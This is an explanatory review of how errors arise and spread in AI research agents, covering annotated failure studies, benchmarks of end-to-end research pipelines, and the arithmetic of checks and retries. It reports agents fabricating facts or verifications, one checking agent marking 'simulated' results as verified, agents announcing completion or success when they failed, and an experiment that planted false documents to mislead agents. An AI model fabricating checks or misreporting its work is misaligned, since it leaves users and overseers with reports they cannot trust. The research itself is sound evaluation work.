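| 1 | Tried several players and events, then picked the 2021 UK Championship final between Zhao Xintong and Luca Brecel as a likely match | It hadn't checked the final against all the conditions |
| 2 | Looked up scores and statistics for that final | None in itself |
| 3 | Called the final a strong candidate and looked up when Zhao turned professional | The question asked about the loser, and Zhao won |
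| 4–6 | Searched for the date when the referee, Ben Williams, became an international referee | None in itself, but it found no date in December |
| 7 | Admitted this, but claimed that Zhao's year, 2016, met the condition for the loser | It used a fact about the winner |
| 8 | Finished with the same match | The breaks, the loser and the referee's date were all still unconfirmed |

The agent had to start with some guess, so it was reasonable to consider this final. It went wrong when it stopped testing that guess. Its searches about the referee were sensible, but they could only add detail about the wrong match. The agent never looked for another match, although the missing December date and the mix-up between winner and loser were both reasons to do so.

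### How many runs contain an error

To find out how common such errors are, Wang, Feng and colleagues collected 2,790 runs by giving 465 questions from GAIA, XBench and BrowseComp to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each in two different harnesses. Two language models proposed possible errors in each run, and two human experts checked the proposals against the log. An error had to be a mistaken or unsupported judgment that the agent committed to and that affected its route to the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent later corrected didn't count.

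The experts found at least one error in 67.7% of runs (1,890), including 97.3% of the runs with a wrong answer and 36.9% of those with a right one. These figures imply that about half of all runs failed, that about 27% of the runs with an error still reached the right answer, and that only about 4% of the runs without an error failed. The experts could see the correct answers as they worked, so they may have looked harder for errors in the failed runs.

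Repaired mistakes didn't count as errors, so the 27% isn't a recovery rate. It also includes runs in which the agent made an unsupported claim but still gave the correct answer. In one of these, the agent had to find the title of a 2008 history essay whose author later gave seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. A subordinate agent reported that the historian Alexis Peri had given seven such talks. The log contains no searches behind this report, and several of the talks weren't clearly about the siege. The lead agent accepted the report, wrote that it had confirmed every condition, and gave the correct title.

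### Searching, deciding and writing the answer

The agents spent more of their runs on searching than on anything else, but the experts marked only 2.9% of the search parts as errors. The rate was 60.5% for parts in which the agent compared candidates or chose one, and 51.8% for parts in which it wrote the final answer.

Some of this gap follows from the definition. A search that misses the best paper usually counts as an error only when the agent draws a conclusion from what it found. The rate for final answers also includes errors carried over from earlier steps. The snooker agent was marked once for choosing the wrong match and again for giving it as the final answer. About half of all runs failed, so a rate near 50% for final answers is unsurprising. The figures therefore don't show that searching is reliable, and Yu and colleagues found that bad queries were the most common failure on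 BrowseComp. Still, the figures suggest that someone reading a long log should start where the agent stops comparing options and treats something as settled.

Gaps in the evidence were the most common error, but runs with such gaps were less likely to fail than runs in which the agent skipped a check, misunderstood a condition or settled on one candidate too early. This makes sense, because a claim without evidence may still be true.

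### Contrary evidence that agents didn't use

In Wang, Wen and colleagues' model of contaminated runs, an agent has some chance of recovery at every step. The researchers also examined 95 real failed runs from six multi-agent systems, which mostly involved answering questions with web search and other tools. They recorded the earliest fault that contributed to the failure in each run. In 42% of runs, it was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never carried out.

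The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. This is early, but the method is biased toward early faults because it identifies the first one in each run. Agents that get stuck also lower the percentage by making their runs longer. If an agent makes a mistake at step 6 of a job that should take 15 steps, then gets stuck until step 33, the mistake sits at 18% of the run instead of 40%.

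Many of the agents had the information they needed to notice the problem:

| Evidence against the error before the run failed | Runs |
|---|---|
| None in the log | 27 |
| In the log, but no agent saw it | 1 |
| An agent received it and never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |

The log contained contrary evidence in 68 runs (72%), and in 60 of those (88%) an agent had received the evidence but did not act on it. In one run, an agent assigned to check results noted that the distances for some gyms were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

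A run described by Wang, Feng and colleagues shows how an agent can explain away evidence of an earlier error. The agent was asked which fruits in a painting by Janet Fish had also been on an ocean liner's breakfast menu in 1949. It found a partial description of the painting that mentioned watermelon, pears and lemons, and treated it as a complete list. Its later searches were about pears and bananas, which should have led it to check the list. Instead it concluded that the painting had no bananas and that the question must be mistaken. The correct answer was pears and bananas.

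Noticing a problem didn't help much either. In 29 of the 95 runs, an agent or a tool flagged that something was wrong. Agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again, but Wang, Wen and colleagues found that no response fully removed the error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but still relied on the same false assumption. The snooker agent, for example, would have kept its error if it had only switched from one website about the referee to another.

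These results are limited because a language model, Claude, annotated the runs, and the researchers had no equivalent human set to check its annotations against. They did have earlier human labels, which marked the step that decided the failure in 88 of the runs. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of that point in 59% of those runs. Exact agreement isn't expected, because an agent can write down a false assumption well before it takes the step that decides the failure.

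The other limit is that all 95 runs failed, so they can't show how often agents recover from an error, and the 88% isn't the chance that an agent will ignore contrary evidence. Suppose agents in 1,000 runs each make an error and then find evidence against it, and 900 of them correct themselves. Someone who studied only the 100 failures would find that agents ignored the evidence every time, even though 900 of the 1,000 used it.

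### Whether propagation is rare or undercounted

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, report what looks like the opposite result, that agents rarely build on earlier errors. They tested deep research agents from Google, OpenAI, Perplexity, Qwen, xAI (Grok) and Salesforce on DeepHalluBench, a set of 100 questions. They chose 75 of these because they tended to make agents hallucinate, and altered the other 25 so that they had no answer. The researchers split each run into single claims and single planned actions and looked for four types of error:

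| Type | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Grounding | Nothing the agent retrieved supports the claim (fabrication), or the cited source doesn't support it but another retrieved source does (misattribution) |
| Noise-induced | The agent retrieved important material but used less relevant material instead |
| Intent | The plan departs from the request or ignores one of its conditions |
| Propagation | A planned action makes sense but depends on an earlier hallucinated claim |

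Grok had the highest fabrication rate, followed by OpenAI's agent, and Perplexity's had the lowest. Salesforce's agent fabricated little but misattributed claims much more often than the others. For the systems that showed their plans, the propagation rate was low, between 0.2% and 1.8% of planned actions.

A low rate per action can still affect many runs. In a sample of 20 runs that people checked by hand, the average run had about 155 actions. At that length, a rate of 1.8% means almost three affected actions per run, and a rate of 0.2% means about one affected action every three runs. A single affected action may send the agent in the wrong direction.

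The method also probably misses some cases of propagation. It looks for propagation only in planned actions, so when an agent derives one false claim from another, the second counts as a fabrication. It discards claims worded with "likely" or "seems" without checking them, so it might have ignored the snooker agent's first mistake, naming a likely match. The model that checked each action could attribute it to either an earlier claim or the user's question, but not both. If an action followed from both, the model could choose the question, and the action wouldn't count as propagation. Human reviewers checked the propagation labels by tracing the cases the method had flagged, which could reveal false alarms but not missed cases.

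Zhan and colleagues also looked for chains of errors, including false claims that follow from one another, in runs by agents from Google, OpenAI and Salesforce. In runs by the Google and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that started a chain came in the first third of the run. If these errors were spread evenly, a third would come then, but an early error also has more later steps that could depend on it. Salesforce's agent made fewer errors that started a chain early in the run, and more than 40% of its errors came in the last third. The chains could include errors that didn't cause one another, because two related false claims may both come from the same misread page.

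Undercounting therefore seems the better explanation for the low propagation rate, though the data don't show how large the undercount is. Propagation could also be damaging when it happens. The researchers used a model to look for the earliest error that led to each wrong answer on the 50 questions with a definite correct response, and for most systems this was often a fabrication in an intermediate summary. But these attributions came from a single model, and nobody reran the agents without the fabrication to see whether they would have answered correctly.

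In the same runs, agents used much less of the material they retrieved late than of what they retrieved early, even though the later documents tended to be more relevant. This may be one reason later evidence can fail to correct an early claim. Some of the late material, though, may have repeated what the agents had already found.

### A false document among the sources

Planting an error gives better evidence of its effects than searching for errors afterwards. Sinha and colleagues did this with wrong answers in a running total, and *Is Deep Research Reliable?* reports a similar experiment with false documents. For each of 100 research tasks, the researchers chose a false conclusion and had a language model write credible-looking documents supporting it. They added these to the sources available to two open-source agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three models. Then they checked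 whether the final report endorsed the false conclusion, not counting reports that only mentioned or refuted it.

Without false documents, no report adopted the false conclusion. With one, 54.7% did on average. Adding more documents raised the rate only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% with three. Moving them from the top to the bottom of the search results hardly changed the rate. Format made more difference, with a rate of 61.0% for documents that looked like academic papers and 37.5% for those that looked like social media posts. A literature agent may be especially vulnerable because most of what it reads looks like a paper. These figures apply only when a false document is available and don't measure how often agents encounter one on the real web.

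The researchers had five models with web search check each document on its own, and kept only the documents that all five rejected as false. Three of those models also ran the agents. So the agents' models could recognize a false document when asked to check it, but often relied on it when writing a report about something else.

The time at which a document arrived made a large difference:

| When the false document arrived | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
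|---|---|---|---|
| Before the research began | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| While the agent gathered evidence | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| Just before it wrote the report | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

An early error therefore does not always reach the report. A false document present from the start was less than half as likely to shape the conclusion as one that arrived just before writing, probably because the agent had time to find better sources. But WebThinker compresses what it reads and drafts its report section by section, so it may have lost some of the false documents without noticing they were false. It could lose good ones just as easily.

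The high rate for late documents is consistent with the finding by Zhan and colleagues that agents neglect late material. An agent can easily ignore one more page in a long series of search results, but it is less likely to overlook a document that arrives just before it writes.

Google's Gemini Deep Research also adopted the false conclusions, in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The researchers couldn't change its search results, so they supplied the documents as local files. An agent might give more weight to a user's files than to web pages, which could raise these rates. Even so, Gemini adopted the conclusion in only 8% of reports when the documents came from institutions with little authority, compared with 46.2% for the open-source agents. Instructing DeerFlow to verify its evidence and having a second agent check its report each reduced adoption but didn't eliminate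 it.

### How well models find errors in a run

Wang, Feng and colleagues also tested whether models can find such errors. Their test, TELBench, contains 1,000 of their runs that had errors. A model reads the question and the whole run, then marks the parts that contain errors. With a simple prompt, four models had F1 scores between 22% and 34%.

The researchers' own method, DRIFT, raised these scores to between 48% and 55%. It first lists the claims the agent relied on, noting where each one entered and which later parts used it. It then checks whether anything in the log supports each claim. Finally, it marks the parts where the agent adopted or reused a claim without adequate support. For most of the models, DRIFT processed roughly two to three times as much text as the simple prompt.

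DRIFT was much worse at finding the first error, which it identified in only 20% to 24% of runs and 7% to 12% of the harder ones. In the snooker run, most of the simpler methods marked only part 7, where the agent confused the winner with the loser. Fixing only that mistake would have sent the agent to look up the loser's year, still for the wrong match. DRIFT found all four errors when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 or DeepSeek-V3.2. But every run in TELBench contains at least one error, so the scores don't measure how often DRIFT would report errors in a run that had none.

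Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Time to REFLECT*, gave models a task that should be easier. They took agents' logs and reports, had a model insert one error into each, and had people check the results. A judging model then scored the original and altered versions separately, and succeeded if it gave the original a higher score. The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of reasoning errors, 54.5% of tool-use errors and 47.5% of errors in reports.

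A tie counted as a failure, and judges that use a coarse scale will often give both versions the same score, so a success rate near chance does not necessarily mean that the judge was guessing. Qwen3-32B succeeded in none of the 140 reasoning cases, which would be almost impossible if it were guessing. The results therefore show mainly that one planted error often leaves the overall score unchanged. An operator who accepts every run above a certain score would miss many such errors.

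Judges had particular trouble telling whether the agent's work was grounded in evidence. GPT-5.4 caught only 37% of these errors, compared with 10 of 11 structural errors in tool use. With a scoring guide, looking at single steps instead of the whole run raised GPT-5.4's success rate on reasoning errors from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. But judges were better at spotting some problems, such as a report that drifts off topic, when they saw the whole run. The snooker agent's first mistake would also be hard to recognize on its own, because it looks like an ordinary guess until the later steps show that the agent never tested it.

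Newer models may judge better than those in *Time to REFLECT*. Until someone tests them, labels that come only from a model, such as those in the study of 95 failed runs, deserve some caution. The labels in that study are at least easier to check than a single score from a judge, because Claude had to point to a specific step.

Some runs fail because of a technical interruption rather than the agents' reasoning. Wang, Wen and colleagues noticed the same error in many failed runs and searched the full collection for its message. In 26 of 58 runs by a system called Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter had blocked a request from the lead agent and stopped the run. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The original annotators blamed an agent other than the lead agent in 21 of these 25 runs, most often the web-browsing agent. It is therefore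 worth running a plain text search for crashes before asking a model to explain why a run failed.

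## Success rates of complete research pipelines

Several research groups have given agents whole projects, from the question or the raw data to a finished result, and counted how often everything came out right. Most of these projects are in computing or biology, where an agent can do all the work on a computer. Complete success is rare in every study. It is less clear how often agents fail because small errors build up over many steps, and how often they fail because they can't do a single step.

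### Ten steps at 70%

Bragg and colleagues provide two sets of 40 end-to-end tasks in which an agent runs a computing experiment and writes it up. Each task has about ten steps, and the score is the average share of steps the agent completes. For the harder set, Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) based the tasks on research trends and neglected problems, and checked only that they were feasible.

The best agent, Asta Panda running on Claude Sonnet 4, completed 70.5% of steps on the first set and 68.2% on the harder one. Bragg and colleagues calculate that if ten steps each succeed 70% of the time, independently of one another, all ten succeed in 2.8% of runs. They report that the actual figure was 1%.

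The calculation explains why complete runs are rare, but it is weak evidence that the steps are independent. If the agent attempted each of the 80 tasks once, a 1% success rate means about one complete run, but the multiplication rule predicts two or three. Even if the rule were correct, there would be one or no complete runs about a third of the time by chance.

The steps probably also differ in difficulty, which lowers the expected success rate of the whole pipeline. If nine steps succeed 77% of the time and the tenth only 10%, the average is still 70%, but all ten succeed in about 0.9% of runs. One very hard step would therefore explain the 1% as well as ten moderately hard ones.

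Grading errors could have a similar effect. A language model grades the steps, and if it wrongly fails 5% of completed steps, a perfect ten-step run passes only 60% of the time. Errors in the agent's favour raise the average score, which makes the predicted success rate for complete runs too high. If such errors added seven points to the average, the correct average would be 63%, which predicts a 1% success rate and would close the gap.

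There is some sign that agents receive undeserved credit. Bragg and colleagues included a baseline agent called Faker. Judging by its name and its cost of 3 cents per task, it wrote up research without doing any. It scored 39.2% on the first set, more than simple general-purpose agents built on o3 (34.9%) and GPT-5 (30.0%), though the margins of error overlap. Some of Asta Panda's 70% may also come from steps that only look complete.

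These results come from 2025 models, and models have become much better at coding since then. According to Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% on SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software. But newer tests of whole research projects still show a wide gap between partial and complete success.

### High scores and few finished workflows

*FrontierChallenge* (Su, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 scientific workflows. The agent receives fixed data and a list of required outputs, so it doesn't have to choose a question. One task supplies 18 microscope images of cells closing a wound. The agent has to measure the gap in each, calculate how fast the cells moved, compare two groups, and deliver a script, two tables, two plots and a report. A run passes only if it meets every requirement.

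GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code did best, each succeeding on 20 of the 97 workflows (20.6%). Their average scores were 87.9 and 86.6 out of 100. The table shows the best results in each field, which may come from different agents.

| Field | Workflows | Highest average score | Highest share completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum chemistry | 20 | 91.7 | 60% |
| Molecular dynamics | 16 | 93.7 | 38% |
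| Life science | 10 | 76.8 | 20% |
| Materials characterization | 22 | 88.1 | 9% |
| Analytical chemistry | 23 | 87.6 | 4% |
| Electrochemistry and environment | 6 | 94.9 | 0% |

Electrochemistry had the highest average score of any field, but none of its 78 runs was complete. Su and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness on each of its six workflows. If a workflow had ten equally weighted requirements and failures were independent, an agent with an average score of 95 would complete about 60% of its runs. The absence of complete runs suggests that each workflow has at least one requirement that agents almost never fully meet.

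Grading errors may account for some of the failures. A language model judges some requirements three times, and the average of the three total scores has to reach 99.9. In electrochemistry, analytical chemistry and materials, 85% to 97% of failed submissions fell short on at least one requirement that the model judged, compared with 43% in quantum chemistry. If a workflow had 20 such requirements and each judgment had a 1% chance of wrongly taking off credit, a perfect submission would pass only 55% of the time. Errors at that rate would lower completion rates considerably, but not to zero.

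An agent's announcement that it has finished is almost no evidence that it succeeded. Of the 970 runs in Claude Code, 849 failed, and 641 of those ended with a message that contained words such as "completed", as did 90% of the successful runs. About 14.5% of the runs that announced completion had passed, compared with 12.5% of all runs.

Technical errors were no better an indicator of whether a run succeeded. At least one tool call went wrong in 94% of the successful runs and 81% of the failed ones, which fits Yu and colleagues' finding that agents recover from most such errors. When a language model rated how the agents had worked, every agent scored lowest on recognizing the limits of its analysis and reasoning about how it could fail.

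Success rates were similar in other tests of mid-2026 models. Claude Fable 5 had the highest success rate on Terminal-Bench's mathematical sciences tasks, at 33.3%.

### Correct analysis, wrong conclusion

In *scBench-Long*, Diks, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked agents 21 questions about gene activity in individual cells. The agents received raw or nearly raw data from five published studies, with no prescribed method, and passed only if their final biological conclusion was exactly right.

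The best combination of model and harness, Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, attempted 21 questions three times each and passed 16 of the 63 runs (25.4%). It answered eight questions correctly at least once and two all three times. If every attempt had an independent 25.4% chance of success, it would be expected to answer about 12 at least once and probably none all three times. Across all 17 combinations, five questions had no correct answers, while the easiest had a success rate of 51%. Success therefore depended heavily on the question, and repeated attempts would probably not help much with the hardest ones.

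Diks and colleagues also had language models score how many key steps each run got right. Failed runs scored 58.7% on average and successful runs 75.9%. A run could evidently reach the right answer while missing a quarter of the credit, either because some steps weren't necessary or because the judges overlooked steps it had completed. Even in the tenth of runs with the highest scores, fewer than half (47 of 106) reached the right answer. Multiplying these scores together would be a poor way to estimate how often an agent reaches the right conclusion.

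Many of the failed runs went wrong in the interpretation. In one task, the agents had to work out which immune cells in a melanoma were attacking the tumour. The literature links certain surface proteins to such cells, and many agents simply chose the cells with the most of those proteins. With these data, they instead needed to combine physical contact with tumour cells and evidence that the immune cells had multiplied.

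Another question was what distinguished tumour cells attached to immune cells. One pattern of gene activity could have caused the attachment, resulted from it, or come from contamination by the immune cell. The right answer was that the data weren't enough to tell which. No agent passed, because those that found the pattern tended to present it as a cause or an effect.

An earlier test by the same group, *scBench* (2026), covered single steps of such analyses. Eight leading models got 29% to 53% of them right. At 53% per step, two independent steps would both succeed 28% of the time, which is close to the best result on the long tasks. The comparison is rough because the models and problems differ, but it suggests that two difficult steps may be enough to make a long task's success rate this low. LatchBio's *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* reports that the best agents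 scored 11.1% on a companion set of 24 questions about cells mapped within tissue.

### Seven stages of a fly experiment

Researchers can separate errors inherited from earlier steps from weakness in a later step by replacing an agent's intermediate output with a correct version and checking whether the rest of the pipeline then works. Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this in *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*. They used an experiment in which biologists control chosen neurons in fruit flies with light and test whether this changes how long the flies keep each foot on the ground.

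To answer the question from video, an agent has to complete seven stages:

1. Track each fly.
2. Convert the tracks to common coordinates.
3. Locate 21 points on each body.
4. Calculate features of the movement.
5. Identify when each fly is walking.
6. Divide each leg's motion into phases on and off the ground.
7. Compare ten genetic lines of flies with a control group.

Horstmann and colleagues tested four agents, built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on each stage separately. Most agents could do stages 2 to 5 reliably. But none of the 12 attempts at tracking the flies passed, and only 2 of the 12 attempts at dividing the leg motion passed. Two of the agents then attempted the whole pipeline, for 12 runs in total. No run got the final comparison right, and together they found only 1 of the 48 effects they should have found.

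Because tracking comes first and always failed, it looks like the obvious culprit. The researchers tested this on the six full runs in which the agents had received instructions for every stage:

| What the final comparison used | Passed with Claude Code | Passed with Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own earlier results | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Correct tracking, the agent's own results for the rest | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
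| Correct results from every earlier stage | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Correct inputs, with the comparison as a separate task | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Correct tracking alone didn't help, because other stages had gone wrong too. With correct results from all the earlier stages, half of the runs passed. On a scale where 1 is a pass, the average score rose from 0.47 to 0.93 for Claude Code and from 0.30 to 0.83 for Codex. Each agent had only three runs, but the rise in scores suggests that the final stage failed mainly because of errors from earlier stages.

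Some stages also got worse as part of a larger job for reasons other than inherited errors. Most agents could reliably locate the points on each fly's body as a standalone task, but they succeeded in only one of the six full runs. The researchers graded this stage on separate test data, so bad tracking couldn't have lowered the result. The agents put less work into the stage during full runs. Claude Code trained its models for fewer rounds, and Codex left out a standard technique that it had always used when this was its only task. Nearly half of the models that agents submitted for this stage and for walking detection didn't follow the required format, so the researchers couldn't evaluate them.

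Multiplying the success rates of the separate stages would therefore overestimate the success of the whole pipeline.

The agents had particular trouble judging their own work. For locating body points, they had labelled examples and a clear measure of error. Every attempt with more than one version improved from first to last, and in nine of 11 the agent submitted its best version. They had no such measure for tracking flies, and in six of eight attempts the agent submitted something worse than its best version, including four where it was worse than the first. Agents did draw the tracks onto the video and look at them, but they often missed obvious mistakes. One submitted solution marked every correctly detected fly in slightly the wrong place and included many false detections.

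### Attempts to produce new research

In all of these tests, the researchers chose the question and already knew what a good answer looked like. An agent doing original research also has to decide what is worth testing and whether the result means anything.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four machine-learning projects in which six agents built on Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning and Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text. One of the four led to a paper, which reported that a plausible way of detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training doesn't work well. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper.

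One success in four attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 81%. Trehan and Chopra also helped the agents by choosing the ideas after consulting the researchers whose papers the ideas built on, stopping most of the failing experiments, and toning down the claims in the final text. Even the successful project might have failed without this help, since the agents didn't notice that some of its output was useless until a person stepped in.

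The other three projects failed while the agents were running or evaluating experiments. In one, the agent had to combine two existing methods, but the training run timed out after 1% of its steps. The agent treated the delay as a fault in the design and switched to a simpler method, so the experiment no longer tested the original idea. In another, an error in reproducing an existing system led to repeated simplifications. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift.

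They list five other recurring problems. Agents defaulted to outdated software from their training data, lost track of earlier decisions, and reported success when results had plainly failed. They also lacked the practical knowledge that papers leave out and designed weak experiments. One agent, for example, tested a hypothesis even though its baseline system performed 95% below the published level.

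In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents more time, money and independence. They took the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers, and asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data in a table differs from the data a model expects. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model usage, and a separate computing budget.

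The agents did all the engineering, including repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments. They produced complete papers, but both got clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

The reviewers criticized the choice of data and experiments and said the evidence didn't support some conclusions. The agent working on the second question had rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly because of small or artificial tests. It had 110 hours left, but instead of looking for a new direction, it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for offers no advantage. The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

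Kirgis and colleagues identify five kinds of failure:

- poor judgment about what makes research publishable
- uncreative responses to problems in the research design
- failure to abandon unpromising approaches
- poor use of time and money
- instructions that the agent followed less and less as the run went on

A separate copy of the model reviewed the papers over 15 rounds and never accepted either one. Many of its criticisms matched those of the human reviewers, so the agents had ample warning of the papers' problems. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they gave too much weight to one lenient outside reviewing tool. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

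Both human reviewers were impressed by the agents' literature reviews, but the final papers made little use of them. The two papers cited 36 and 16 works, compared with 69 and 52 in the original papers.

People helped less than in Trehan and Chopra's projects, fixing a fault in the harness, extending the deadline by a day and asking for clearer writing. The study covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the scores were far below the level needed for acceptance, and a further run with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems.

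### Differences in task, standard and human help

Agents do better when the goal is clear from the start. Kirgis and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier experiment where a similar agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, created and released an iPhone app by itself. They also mention OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. This does not appear in the 81-page document describing the model.

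A researcher who gives an agent one piece of a project has already decided that the piece is worth doing and how it fits with the rest. The agents that wrote the two rejected papers had to make those decisions themselves and made them badly.

The standards also differ. A developer soon finds out if an app doesn't work, but a paper can be free of technical errors and still be rejected as uninteresting. Su and colleagues fail a submission if it misses one requirement, while Diks and colleagues judge only the final answer. None of these standards resembles that of a mathematical proof, which a program can check line by line.

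Human help makes the largest difference when tasks follow one another. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a three-hour task without help. A 40-hour week contains about 13 such tasks. If the agent did them in sequence, with independent failures and no repairs, all 13 would succeed about once in 8,000 attempts. A researcher who checked each result would have to redo or repair six or seven of the 13. An agent can therefore save its users a lot of time even if it can't finish a week's project alone.

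The choice of model also affects the results. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited Claude Fable 5's abilities in AI research. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models and more papers. Those models may well do better on open questions, but as with METR's time horizons, we can't infer how much better from progress on work that is easy to check.

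### Compounding errors or one hard step

If errors compound, correcting an early result should improve later ones, and repeated runs of the same task should fail at different steps. If one step is too hard, the runs should keep failing at that step, even when all the earlier steps are correct.

The fly experiment is the clearest case of compounding, because supplying correct inputs fixed half of the final comparisons. Errors also compounded in Trehan and Chopra's projects. Once an agent had replaced the method it was supposed to test, careful work afterwards couldn't make the experiment answer the original question. In both studies the agents also did worse on larger tasks, so the success rate per step wasn't constant.

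The questions in *scBench-Long* look more like single hard steps. Agents often completed much of the analysis and then drew the wrong conclusion, and there were some questions that no agent answered correctly. The electrochemistry workflows may be similar, but nobody has published which requirement the agents kept missing or whether the grading was too strict.

Kirgis and colleagues' study is the strongest evidence that a project can fail without errors building up. Subordinate agents made up or misreported results five times, and each time the lead agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught the error before it reached the final draft. The papers failed anyway, because the agents chose weak tests and drew conclusions too early. Those decisions affected everything that followed, but the agents repeatedly passed up chances to reverse them.

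The correct explanation affects which steps are most worth improving. In the example above, nine steps of a ten-step task have a 77% success rate and one has a 10% success rate. Raising the nine to 90% would increase end-to-end success from about 1% to 4%, while raising only the hard step to 77% would increase it to about 7%.

A user can run a small version of the fly test on a literature agent. If the agent wrongly concludes that method A beats method B, the user can give it a complete list of the relevant papers, with the correct results already extracted, and ask again. If the agent now reaches the right conclusion, the fault lay in the searching or the reading. Otherwise, the agent is weighing the evidence badly, and finding more papers won't help.

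## Making a long pipeline more reliable

If a literature review takes ten steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, the multiplication rule gives it a 35% chance of finishing without an error. An operator can cut steps, improve them, check each one and retry any that fail, repeat each one and take a vote, or have a person step in at chosen points. The table applies these remedies to the same ten steps, assuming every step is necessary and independent of the others. The last column counts each attempt and each check by a model as one call.

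| Remedy | Success per step | Success of the run | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 35% | 10 |
| Three steps removed | 90% | 48% | 7 |
| Error rate halved | 95% | 60% | 10 |
| Check that catches 80% of errors, retry succeeds 90% of the time | 97.2% | 75% | 21 |
| Same check, retry succeeds 50% of the time | 94% | 54% | 21 |
| Majority of three independent attempts | 97.2% | 75% | 30 |
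| Majority of three attempts that share all their mistakes | 90% | 35% | 30 |
| A person corrects three of the steps | 100% on three, 90% on seven | 48% | 10 |

### Fewer steps and better steps

Removing a step helps only if the work is no longer needed or something more reliable does it. A program can remove duplicate records or look up identifiers with almost no errors, so giving it three of the ten steps raises the run's chance of success to about 48%. Combining two steps in one prompt doesn't help if the model still has to get both right, because the combined step then succeeds only 81% of the time. It may even make the run less reliable, as Wu and colleagues found when they asked for ten papers in one request.

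A stronger model can make each step more reliable, and so can better organization. *PANINI-DR* (Turali, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) tested a research agent that splits a question into subquestions and gives each to a separate researcher agent. In a reduced version of the system, adding a structured plan and a shared record of findings raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.3% on 150 questions from BrowseComp-Plus. The plan also helped the agents build on what they found. They used 77% of newly recorded names in a later search with the plan, compared with 32% without it.

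### A check and a retry

The earlier formula for retries combined two chances that are worth separating. If a check catches a share d of all errors and a retry fixes a share r of those, the success rate per step is

p + (1 − p) × d × r

With p = 0.9, d = 0.8 and r = 0.9, the success rate is 0.972 per step and 75% for the run. But r will usually be lower than p, because the steps that fail tend to be the hard ones. An agent that misread a table once may well misread it again. If r is 0.5, the success rate falls to 0.94 per step and 54% for the run.

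Returning an agent to an earlier point and trying again doesn't help if its plan is wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs and judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35. In 56, the agent had a faulty plan or policy and would have followed it again.

Checks also reject good work. If the check in the example rejects 10% of correct results, and the agent redoes them with its usual 90% success rate, the success rate drops from 97.2% to 96.3% per step and from 75% to 69% for the whole run.

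A check can be useful even without a retry, because it can hold back bad results. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a final check on retail tasks rejected 61% of the invalid runs and 17% of the correct ones. Applied to 100 of the ten-step runs, a check with the same rejection rates would let through 29 correct reports and 26 wrong ones. The user would get fewer correct reports, but 53% of the reports delivered would be correct, up from 35%.

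### How well checks work in practice

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, measured d and r for ten agents that work through a command line. They scored the agent's first complete solution in each run and compared the score with the result of the agent's own checks. The agents almost always checked their work. On average they caught 61% of the wrong solutions, repaired 49% of those they caught, and passed 90% of the correct ones.

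With these rates, the ten-step run would succeed about 49% of the time, or 44% if false alarms do the same damage as before. The agents in this study could test their work by running it. That is rarely possible with a literature review, so an agent's checks on its reading may well be worse.

Only 52% of the solutions that passed the check were correct, mainly because so many were wrong to begin with. The averages imply that only about three in ten first solutions were right. If nine in ten had been right, about 95% of those passing the same check would have been correct. A pass therefore means little unless we know roughly how often the work is right before the check.

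The most direct evidence on research agents comes from Turali and colleagues, who ran their system with and without verification. In the full version, a separate agent checks whether the cited evidence supports each finding and rules out plausible alternatives before other agents build on the finding. The version without verification also lacked some automatic checks on citations.

| Question set | Without verification | With verification | Increase in text processed |
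|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 57.3% | 73.3% | 2.3 times |
| FRAMES (combining facts from several sources) | 69.5% | 79.5% | 3.6 times |
| MoNaCo (mostly lists of answers, scored by F1) | 51.7% | 58.3% | 6.1 times |

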